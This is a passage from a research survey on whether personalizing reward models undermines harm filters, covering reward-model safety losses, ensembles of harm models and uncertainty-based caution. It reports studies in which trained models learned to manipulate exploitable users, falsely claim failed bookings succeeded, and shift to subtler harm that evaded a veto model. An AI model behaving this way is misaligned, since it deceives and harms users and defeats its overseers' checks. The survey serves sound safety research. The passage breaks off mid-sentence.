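A language model's reward often discourages harm even without a separate harm model, because some people in its training data preferred safe answers. If fitting the reward to one person removes this effect, a shared harm model must prevent more of the harm. *When Personalization Meets Reality* tested whether personalization removes it and compared eight ways to learn personal preferences. The most accurate method combined a user's own preferences with common ones, and it beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%.

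For the safety test, the researchers started with a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on individual users' comparisons and tested it before and after on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. Many of the safety items pair a refusal of a dangerous request with an answer that complies.

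| Dataset | Whose preferences | Comparisons | Share with any disagreement | Accuracy on the user's choices | Safety and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 synthetic users | 53,000 | 100% | Rose | Fell |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models, treated as users | 333,000 | 87% | Rose | Fell |
| TL;DR | 5 people who rated summaries | 179,000 | 49% | Stable | Stable |

Losses on RewardBench reached 20%. They occurred on the two datasets where fitting individual users improved predictions, so in this small sample the developers who would benefit most from personalization also faced the largest losses.

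The experiment shows that the reward stops helping the safety filter. It doesn't show users getting past the filter, because it involved no harm model and generated no answers. Suppose a common reward gives a refusal 3 points and a harmful answer 1 point, while a reward fitted to one user gives the refusal 1 point and the harmful answer 2. If the harm model accepts the harmful answer by mistake, best-of-N still returns the refusal with the common reward, but returns the harmful answer with the personal reward. Results with the Beaver and Skywork rewards showed that a reward's ranking of accepted answers can determine whether more search raises or lowers the hacking rate.

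The P-SOUPS result also weakens the argument that ordinary tastes are harmless. The preferences in that dataset concern expertise, informativeness and style, yet learning them made the reward model worse at safety. One possible reason is that refusals are uninformative, so a user who likes informative answers appears to like compliance. Another is that fine-tuning on data with few safety examples can erase what the model learned earlier. The TL;DR result is inconclusive because fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy there and may have changed the model very little.

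Two of the three datasets are synthetic, and the largest has eight users with far more data than most people would provide. Real users might move a reward model less, and perhaps more erratically. *One Adapts to Any* suggests adding terms to the training loss to keep personal rewards within acceptable limits.

### Training on feedback from a few exploitable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides the best evidence on how optimization responds to differences between individuals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained one model for all users, but the model could see a description of each user and adapt to it. A language model simulated the users, reading each conversation and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

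Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected conversations between the current model and the simulated users, then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. They used four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as abusing a substance, and rewarded encouragement.
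- In the booking setting, the assistant's booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about the error.
- In the action-advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did it had a good experience in the short term and rated the assistant higher.
- In the political setting, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

In all four settings, the model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful wishes, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme opinions. Experiments with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters had similar results.

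It is unrealistic for all therapy users to reward harmful answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them exploitable, meaning that such answers could win their approval. The descriptions of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior with them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when few users were exploitable, and it persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

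A simple calculation shows why a small share offers little protection. Let $p$ be the share of exploitable users, and suppose a harmful answer earns $a$ more points than a safe one from an exploitable user and $b$ fewer points from anyone else. A model that gives everybody the same answer gains from the harmful one only if

$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose a harmful answer gains reward $a$ with exploitable users, who make up a share $p$ of all users, and loses $b$ with everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful answer raises its average reward only when $pa > (1-p)b$, which at $p = 0.02$ means $a > 49b$. A model that can tell them apart gives the harmful answer only to exploitable users and gains $a$ each time. A smaller $p$ gives the model less feedback to learn from, but it doesn't change which behavior earns the most. Averaging over users therefore partly protects a single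 common reward, and personalization removes that protection. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would make the problem worse, though they did not test this.

The harm was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

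### What the veto model missed

Williams and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles a shared harm model. A veto model, GPT-4o-mini, removed training conversations it judged harmful, whoever the user was. In one of the four variants tested, the veto model answered a general question about harm, and in another it followed a written list of principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed conversations rated above 2. The fourth kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoing often reduced harmful behavior, but no variant was clearly the best.

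In the therapy and political settings, the veto model recognized most of the harmful conversations, because an assistant that encourages substance abuse or endorses an extreme opinion does so openly. The trained model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that the veto model had let through, and its behavior was more extreme than in any of them. This happened because removing training examples doesn't prevent a model from generalizing beyond the ones that remain. Judging by the veto model's accuracy on the training conversations, using it to filter the trained model's answers would probably have caught many of the harmful ones.

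In the booking and action-advice settings, the veto model missed much of the harm. With vetoing, the booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That looks like ordinary advice unless one knows that the tool has just failed and that the assistant gains from the change of plan. The action-advice model often did harm by leaving out a risk, which a judge that looks for harmful statements can easily miss. A filter on the answers would have the same difficulty.

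The booking result is the closest example in language models of optimization moving into a blind spot. After the veto model blocked one way of earning approval, further training produced another that it accepted. The theorems of Wachi and colleagues don't cover this kind of repeated steering. The evidence is limited, though, because the users were simulated, the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and they call the action-advice feedback unrealistic. GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the behavior, so the evaluation may share some of the veto model's errors and make vetoing look better than it was.

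Later work suggests that newer judges have the same weakness. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that a company instructs to promote one of two options. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other. The customer's message either disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," or stated the opposite. To isolate targeting, they calculated how much the instruction raised the rate at which replies used the customer's disclosure as pressure, then subtracted the corresponding increase for the opposite message.

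Twelve of the 15 models used distress or financial strain in this way. Among the nine open models, the targeting effect was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress when the instructions openly stated the goal. The models put less pressure on customers who said they understood little than on those who said they understood a lot, so they didn't target every weakness.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether exploitative replies could be detected from the conversation. Half the replies in their test sets were exploitative, so guessing would be right half the time. Language models used as judges without special training were right at most 62% of the time on average. Detectors trained on labeled examples reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. This supports the idea behind refitting a harm model on the outputs it has to judge,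 but also shows the main difficulty, which is that the labels have to cover the right cases. However, Jiang and colleagues set the goals through written instructions and didn't train the assistants on anyone's feedback.

Real users' ratings may not correct the problem. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that a participant chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

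These results make it harder to rely on the proposal in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026). Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization can lead to psychological manipulation, but considers the danger manageable if universal safety constraints limit how far models adapt. The veto model was such a constraint, and it did worst on subtle manipulation.

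### Personal memories without a personal reward

Many assistants personalize without optimizing any reward. They store facts from earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to the prompt. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* introduced PS-Bench, a benchmark that measures how such memories affect safety. The researchers gave agents the conversation histories of ten invented users, about ordinary topics such as hobbies, work and plans, and then sent the agents harmful requests from existing safety benchmarks. They compared each agent with a version that had no memory but otherwise the same prompt. An automatic judge, which agreed closely with human labels, decided whether each answer was harmful.

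| Language model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, range over five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |

Relative to the versions without memory, the increases ranged from 15.8% for GPT-4o-mini (from 23.1% to 26.8%) to 243.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 9.0% to 30.9%). These percentages somewhat exaggerate the differences between the models, because the same rise is a larger percentage of a low starting rate. The researchers attribute part of the variation to how the systems store memories. Mem0, which keeps abstract summaries, had the smallest increase with four of the five models, the exception being GPT-4o.

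The researchers call the mechanism intent legitimation, meaning that harmless background makes a harmful request look justified. To test it, they added ordinary conversations about a single theme, such as illness, loneliness or lack of money, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o and one memory system, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to the theme. For other requests, the rate stayed about the same or fell. Users with different lives can therefore receive different kinds of harmful answers from the same model.

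This resembles the claim that different rewards find different blind spots, but in PS-Bench it was the language model's own tendency to refuse that weakened. Nothing was optimized for the user, and there was no separate harm model. The benchmark also can't reveal a harm model's blind spots, because it counts an answer as harmful only if the automatic judge flags it, so a harm model as good as that judge would have caught every counted answer. A harm model given only the request and the answer would also have no access to the memories that misled the assistant.

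Even so, memories increase the number of harmful answers a harm model has to catch. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful answers, regardless of the user. On requests like those in PS-Bench, a rise in harmful answers from 9.0% to 30.9% would then increase the undetected ones from about 0.45% to 1.5% of all answers. Reward optimization would therefore start with a larger share of undetected harmful answers. This calculation is an inference, and it assumes that memories don't change how easily the harm model recognizes harm.

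Two other evaluations of personal context had opposite results. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 13 models user profiles and memories. It reports that the models did worse by an average of 61.7% on sycophancy, 41.7% on narrowing answers to what a user already prefers, and 45.9% on using personal information needlessly. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for individual students, found that student profiles raised the average safety score of every model it compared.

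The difference in tasks can explain the conflict. CASTLE tests answers whose safety depends on the student, so the profile contains information needed for a safe answer. The requests in PS-Bench are harmful regardless of who sends them, so a profile can only make a harmful request seem justified. CASTLE's gains are also averages, and Diaconescu and colleagues, who adjusted a model's use of toxic language to individual users without retraining it, warn that average performance can hide disparities between demographic groups. They add that overly permissive adaptation could weaken safeguards.

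### Which step each experiment supports

Each experiment supports one step in the argument, and none tests all the steps together.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Brown | The goal, and whether a learned safety score applied | The safety rules and the learned score | One score can constrain several rewards if its training data cover the behavior they encourage |
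| *When Personalization Meets Reality* | The user whose choices the reward model learned | The starting reward model and the safety test | Personal rewards can stop ranking safe answers above unsafe ones |
| Wachi and colleagues | The reward that ranked the answers | The answers and the filter | The reward determines whether search finds the filter's misses |
| Williams and colleagues | The share of exploitable users and the type of veto | The starting model and the training method | Optimization finds harm that suits particular users, and can replace harm that a filter catches with harm that it misses |
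| Jiang and colleagues | The assistant's hidden goal and the customer's disclosure | The decision and the model | Judges without special training often miss manipulation that exploits a vulnerability |
| *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* | The presence and theme of personal memories | The requests and the language model | Personal context changes how often a model answers harmfully, and on which subjects |

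## Do ensembles of harm models catch more?

These experiments used at most one harm model at a time. A developer can instead run several on each answer and combine their scores. Such an ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, since one may catch a harmful answer that another misses. It can't correct an error that all its members share.

Nearly all the evidence comes from ensembles of reward models, and nobody appears to have published an experiment optimizing a language model against an ensemble of harm classifiers. Dai and colleagues trained a single cost model, and the follow-up methods that Chittepu and colleagues list change the constraint or the training method, not the number of harm models.

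### Combining several harm scores

The easiest way to build an ensemble is to train the same model several times on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Members can also differ in their training labels or in the pretrained language model they start from.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining reward scores. Rewritten for $J$ harm scores $c_1, \dots, c_J$, the rules are

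$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j c_j, \qquad c_{\text{worst}} = \max_j c_j, \qquad c_{\text{spread}} = c_{\text{mean}} + \frac{\gamma}{J}\sum_j (c_j - c_{\text{mean}})^2$$

For a reward, the worst case is the lowest score in the ensemble. For harm, it is the highest. The third rule adds a multiple $\gamma$ of the variance among members, so an answer looks more harmful when they disagree. Suppose five harm models score answers from the blood-pressure example as follows, with invented numbers and $\gamma = 0.5$:

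| Answer | Five harm scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's letter, if one model recognizes the harm | −1, −2, +2, −1.5, −0.5 | −0.6 | +2 | +0.37 |
| Ben's letter, if none does | −1, −1.5, −0.5, −1, −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| The two-line reply | −3, −2.5, −3.5, −3, −3 | −3 | −2.5 | −2.95 |

The mean accepts the letter even when one of the five models detects the harm, because the other four scores outweigh its score. The other two rules reject the letter in that case. If all five models miss the harm, every rule accepts the letter.

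A worst-case ensemble accepts an answer only if every member does, so it misses a harmful answer only when all members miss it. It also rejects any safe answer that even one member rejects. One of the cost models that Pandit and colleagues tested rejected most safe answers, and any worst-case ensemble that included it would reject them too.

The scores must also be on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the highest or lowest score in the ensemble is meaningless if the members' zero points differ, as they can after Bradley–Terry training. They add a small loss term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Safety labels like those of Dai and colleagues already fix the zero point, but some harm models learn from comparisons alone, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence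 Safety Constraints* (2025).

### Members that differ only in their seeds

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, this time using ensembles of reward models. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five small reward models on the same labels with different seeds, then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them.

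In best-of-N with up to 12,500 draws, all three rules achieved a higher final gold reward than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The worst-case and spread rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, the worst-case and spread rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to do the same, which lowered its performance considerably.

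The members' disagreement during training suggests why. With flipped labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the spread rule. Optimizing the mean had moved the model toward answers that some members overrated. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped very little. The gains from ensembling added to those from larger reward models and more training data.

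These results may overstate how much ensembles of harm models catch. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, but people who label letters like Ben's might make systematic errors, and five models trained on those labels would all learn the same errors.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

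On ordinary test data, the 25 models performed about equally well. The largest ones that judged summaries were right 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But pairs of these models agreed on the best of 64 summaries only 43% of the time if they shared pretraining, and 26% if they didn't. The preference data didn't determine how to score unusual answers, and each model scored them differently.

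Models that share pretraining also share errors. One of the large models gave its favorite of 64 summaries an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. A developer who checks one harm model with another built on the same base would therefore probably underestimate its errors. Checking a harm model with itself is worse still, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses its own cost model to report how harmful its trained models' answers are.

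Next, Eisenstein and colleagues optimized language models against ensembles of five. The table shows the reward that a larger model gave the resulting answers in the task of being a helpful assistant, with the smallest reward models and the mean rule:

| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Five seeds, one pretrained model | Five pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
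| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Under a strong penalty the three were nearly equal. Under the weakest penalty, where optimization was most intense, the ensemble with varied pretraining did far better than the other two, but worse than it had at 0.05. Judging by these numbers, a developer who optimizes only mildly for each user would gain little from an ensemble, while one who optimizes heavily would gain more but still risk overoptimization.

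The two studies disagree about the best rule. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the mean usually performed at or near the top, and the worst case did worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better only with small reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues' reward models were also small, so both results are consistent with cautious rules helping when the ensemble members are noisy. Neither comparison shows which rule is best for a harm filter, which compares a score with a threshold instead of ranking answers.

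### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the trained models' answers that even the ensembles with varied pretraining had not prevented. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training, about half of the answers were lists, whether the model was trained against the ensemble or against any one of three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. The members all associated these features with quality, so they didn't disagree about them.

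In another task, the reward was a classifier that judged whether a summary agreed with its source. Ensembles brought only small gains there, and varying the members' pretraining hardly helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every member rewarded very short summaries, which also contained fewer numbers. Of their three tasks, this one is the most like harm classification, because the classifier learned from labels on individual examples and an answer could score well by saying little. The members of a harm ensemble might similarly all favor evasive answers, but this is an inference from that resemblance, since the experiment didn't measure harm.

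Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push a language model toward answers where all members of the ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Why agreement doesn't show that an answer is safe

Afrin and Shihab turn this into a calculation. Let $e_j$ be the amount by which member $j$ underestimates an answer's harm. Suppose every member's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and errors of different members have an average correlation of $\rho$. The mean of $J$ errors then has variance

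$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

because the sum of the errors contains $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, and averaging divides the total by $J^2$. With five members and a correlation of 0.6, the result is $0.68\sigma^2$, so the five are worth about 1.5 independent members, as the earlier formula for panels of judges also gives. Ten members with the same correlation are worth about 1.6, and no number of them is worth more than $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$.

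To see where the limit comes from, split each error into a shared part $g$ and a separate part $u_j$ that is independent of the others:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

Disagreement here is the variance among the members' scores for an answer, which the spread rule adds. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, the five members have a shared variance of 0.6 and a separate variance of 0.4. Adding members can remove only the $0.4/5 = 0.08$ that comes from the separate parts. The average disagreement, 0.32, doesn't depend on the shared part, so the members can agree closely while all being badly wrong.

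Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other way of using the scores would help. Write each score as $c_j = q - e_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true degree of harm. Take any function $h$ of the answers that averages zero, and replace $q$ with $q + h$ and every $e_j$ with $e_j + h$. The scores don't change, so no calculation based on them can tell the two situations apart. For instance, if five harm models all score Ben's letter −1, they may be right, or the true score may be +3 and each model may be underestimating it by 4. If such letters make up 1% of the answers, lowering the true scores of all the others by about 0.04 keeps the average of $h$ at zero. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, or assumptions about how the errors are structured.

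The error that ensemble members share matters more as the number of sampled answers grows. The earlier bound for light-tailed errors also applies to an ensemble if $v$ is the variance proxy of the averaged error. The expected largest error among $K$ answers to one prompt is then at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, plus a prompt-wide offset. If $v$ falls in proportion to the variance, five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 have the same bound at 256 draws as a single model at about 43. In simulations with normally distributed errors, which satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, the average largest error stayed below the bound in all 120 settings.

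The offset is an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Afrin and Shihab point out that it can't change which answer a judge ranks highest. But a harm filter compares scores with zero, so if every ensemble member underestimates the harm of all answers to a certain kind of question, the filter will accept harmful answers more often, even if the members rank those answers perfectly.

### Measuring a common error with two anchors

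To measure the members' errors, a developer needs an outside estimate of true harm, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Human ratings could serve as one, but anchors have errors too. If an anchor overstates the harm of an answer by one point, every member's estimate seems one point too low, on top of any real error. The anchor's noise therefore looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

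One remedy for anchor noise is to use two anchors whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. The developer estimates the members' errors once with each anchor, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Because the noise in the two sets is unrelated, only the true covariance remains. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the one-anchor estimate rose to 1.63 when the anchor was very noisy, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at about 0.62.

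For a limit that doesn't assume normally distributed errors, they take two answers to each of $m$ prompts. Let $\Delta_i^{(1)}$ and $\Delta_i^{(2)}$ be the difference between the ensemble's errors on the two answers to prompt $i$, measured with each anchor. Then

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}$$

estimates the variance of the ensemble's error within a prompt. They add a margin for the limited sample and convert the result into a limit on the error of the selected answer. This requires scores with a known range.

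Afrin and Shihab tried it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. With 80 pairs, the median estimate was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61. All 855 limits they calculated were as high as the score range allowed, so none was informative. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

For harm, this would mean judging 100,000 pairs of answers in two independent ways. One audit could serve all users who choose among the reference model's answers, since the limit covers any choice among them. It wouldn't cover users whose models had been trained away from the reference. Taking differences also removes any offset shared by all answers to a prompt, but a filter is sensitive to that offset.

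Finding independent anchors is also hard. Two learned judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Judging harm is more like judging responses to open-ended prompts than judging mathematics. Two panels of people would probably agree better, but if both underestimate the danger of letters like Ben's, their errors aren't independent and the audit would miss them.

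### Tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of up to five public reward models from three model families. In one audit, four of them were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the models were measured against a single learned judge, whose noise looks like error they share. When the ensemble chose among 32 answers per prompt from a small language model, going from one judge to four reduced how much it overrated its choice from 1.19 to 0.80. The loss in quality compared with the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. They tested only one panel of each kind, so they can't separate the effect of more judges from that of better ones.

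A second audit corrected this by testing all 31 combinations of the five judges on the same mathematics answers. At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems, and the mean of all five judges picked a correct one for 10% of the problems. The full ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule was reliably better than the mean, including the worst case and a weighting based on the judges' error covariance. The ensemble mostly made the scores more accurate and improved the choice of answer only a little.

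Larger models from many developers appear to have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab cite an analysis by Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Many users against one ensemble

Suppose five harm models each have 50 blind spots, like the invented one above, and ten of those are common to all five. A developer combines the models in a worst-case filter. If users whose blind spot the filter now covers get safe answers instead, 20 of 10,000 users are exposed on average, down from 100. But because their rewards vary, those 20 users still find about 8.6 of the ten remaining blind spots, the same share as with a single model.

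Under the light-tailed bound, too, serving more users raises the largest expected error and an ensemble lowers it. At 256 draws per user, five members with a correlation of 0.6 compensate for the growth from one user to about 56, and an unlimited number would compensate for growth to about 300. With a million users, five members would reduce the bound from 6.7 to 5.5 times the typical error of one model, still above the 4.1 for a single user without an ensemble.

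Ensemble members trained on the same pooled labels will probably share many errors. They will almost certainly share errors on answers that harm only a small fraction of readers, because any harm model trained on enough pooled labels accepts those answers. More data makes the members more alike, so they make the same mistake for those readers more consistently.

### Which differences would help

Combining harm models trained with different seeds reduces the noise from training, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results favor using models with different pretraining when a developer has the resources. Public harm classifiers already offer some variety. Of the four that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares, MD-Judge starts from a Mistral model, ShieldGemma 2 from Gemma, and the other two from Llama models. But classifiers with different names can share an origin. *ThinkGuard* (2025)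 notes that Aegis Guard, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, behaves much like the original.

Developers already combine safety classifiers and other defenses. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), they generally assume, without measuring it, that these defenses fail on different inputs because the methods look different. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 missed only two harmful answers in the least favorable style, so a worst-case ensemble of all four classifiers would miss at most those two. The ensemble would catch more than Llama Guard 3 alone only if at least one of the other three classifiers caught one of them.

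Ensemble members that receive different information seem more promising against the blind spots of pooled judgments. One member could receive the user's health conditions and catch advice that is dangerous for that user, while another receives only the prompt and the answer. If the user's profile made a harmful request look justified, as the memories did in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, the second member could still reject the answer, because a worst-case ensemble rejects any answer that one member rejects. Training members on labels from doctors, or from groups whose judgments differ from the majority's, would also give them different errors. These are inferences from how the ensemble combines its members' judgments and what kinds of harm the models miss, and nobody appears to have tested them. Each added member also makes the ensemble reject more safe answers.

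### The cost of running several models

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed an ensemble of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each. Training took about four hours, compared with one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch of 32 answers took 1.54 seconds, compared with 0.38. At these speeds, scoring 256 candidate answers to one question would take about 12 seconds instead of 3.

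Ensembles need less compute when their members share parts. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on one reward model, which reduced overoptimization compared with a single score. Fu and Xue train several copies of some of a model's layers, then merge them into one model of the original size. The merged model took twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model and was just as fast to use. In reinforcement learning it generally reached a higher gold reward than the four-model ensembles, though the gold reward still declined after its peak. The gold model had learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the reward models' errors. Members with the same pretraining had much in common in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, so members that share most of a network probably have even more errors in common.

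Fu and Xue also tested one of the few ensembles trained on harmlessness comparisons. It predicted less than 58.4% of people's choices under every rule for combining the scores, while guessing would get 50%. They measured only this ensemble's accuracy, and trained language models with other ensembles that had learned general preferences.

A hard filter can skip most of the harm scoring. The developer sorts the candidates by personal reward, checks them from the top, and returns the first one that every harm model accepts. This gives the same answer as filtering all the candidates first. If the ensemble accepts 90% of answers regardless of their reward, five harm models need fewer than six evaluations per question on average, instead of the 1,280 needed to score all 256 candidates. The reduction is smaller if the ensemble tends to reject users' favorite answers. Reinforcement learning with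 a harm penalty can't skip this scoring, because it needs a harm score for every answer sampled in training. A developer who trained a separate model for each user against five harm models would do five times as much harm scoring per user as with one harm model.

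## Does acting on the harm model's uncertainty help?

The spread among an ensemble's members is one estimate of uncertainty, but it requires running several models. A single model can provide an estimate too. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods for reward models, includes one that treats only the weights of a model's final layer as uncertain. If $e(x,y)$ is the model's internal representation of an answer and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty that remains about those weights after training, the variance of the score is

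$$\sigma^2(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\, e(x,y)$$

The variance for an answer is small if the training data contained many answers with similar representations, and large if it contained few. A developer can judge answers with a large variance more strictly. This helps against errors that come from scarce data but does little against errors that the harm model makes with high confidence.

### Too few labels or real disagreement

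Suppose one kind of answer has 3,000 labels, 1,000 of them "harmful", and another kind has three labels, one of them "harmful". The best estimate for both is that a third of people would call such an answer harmful, which is a score of $\log(0.5) \approx -0.7$. The standard error of a score estimated from $n$ labels with a harmful share $p$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which is about 0.04 for the first kind and 1.2 for the second.

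Statisticians call uncertainty from scarce data epistemic, and more labels reduce it. The first kind of answer has almost no epistemic uncertainty, but people still split two to one on it, and another 3,000 labels wouldn't change that. Statisticians call this second type of uncertainty aleatoric, and a developer has to decide how much of it to tolerate. For example, to accept only answers that fewer than 10% of people would call harmful, the developer would set the threshold at $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. The choice matters because Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

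Being cautious where data is scarce also can't protect a minority of vulnerable readers. If an answer harms few people, more labels only increase the harm model's confidence that the answer is acceptable.

### Raising the harm score of unfamiliar answers

A pessimistic harm score adds a multiple $k$ of the uncertainty to the estimate:

$$\tilde c(x,y) = c(x,y) + k\,\sigma(x,y)$$

The next table applies it to the blood-pressure example with invented uncertainties. The long answers have a larger $\sigma$ because the reference model rarely writes them. A fourth, familiar answer has the same harm score as Ben's letter.

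| Answer | $c$ | $\sigma$ | $k=1$ | $k=4.1$ | $k=6.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines: keep taking it and ask your doctor | −3 | 0.3 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| A short note that a doctor may lower the dose | −1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Ben's letter | −1 | 1.4 | +0.4 | +4.7 | +8.4 |
| The long, kind explanation | −6 | 1.4 | −4.6 | −0.3 | +3.4 |

At $k=1$, the short note passes and the letter doesn't, although the harm model scores them equally. Ben then gets the kind explanation, which is safe and which he likes almost as much.

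If the true harm score were at most $c + k\sigma$ for every possible answer, every accepted answer would be safe, regardless of the number of users or their rewards. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) proves a guarantee of this type for robots. Its method adds a multiple of the uncertainty in a learned model of the environment to the predicted cost, and switches to a known cautious policy when the total would exceed the safety budget. The proof requires that, with high probability, the true environment lies within the model's error bars for every state and action. For a harm model, a bound that holds for 99% of answers wouldn't be enough, because optimization can concentrate on the other 1%.

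The earlier argument about light-tailed errors suggests how large $k$ has to be. If each error, divided by its own $\sigma$, has a tail no heavier than a standard normal's, then with 95% probability $k = 4.1$ covers one user who chooses among 256 answers from the reference model, and $k = 6.7$ covers a million such users. This is better for Ana than one stricter threshold for everybody. Her two-line reply was rejected when the developer set such a threshold to cover a million users, but it passes here because its uncertainty is small.

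### Deriving the amount of caution

When the harm score is a penalty in training, theory can suggest how much caution to add. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single reward for each answer with a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards. They imagine an adversary who can swap $p$ for a worse distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best choice is the effective reward:

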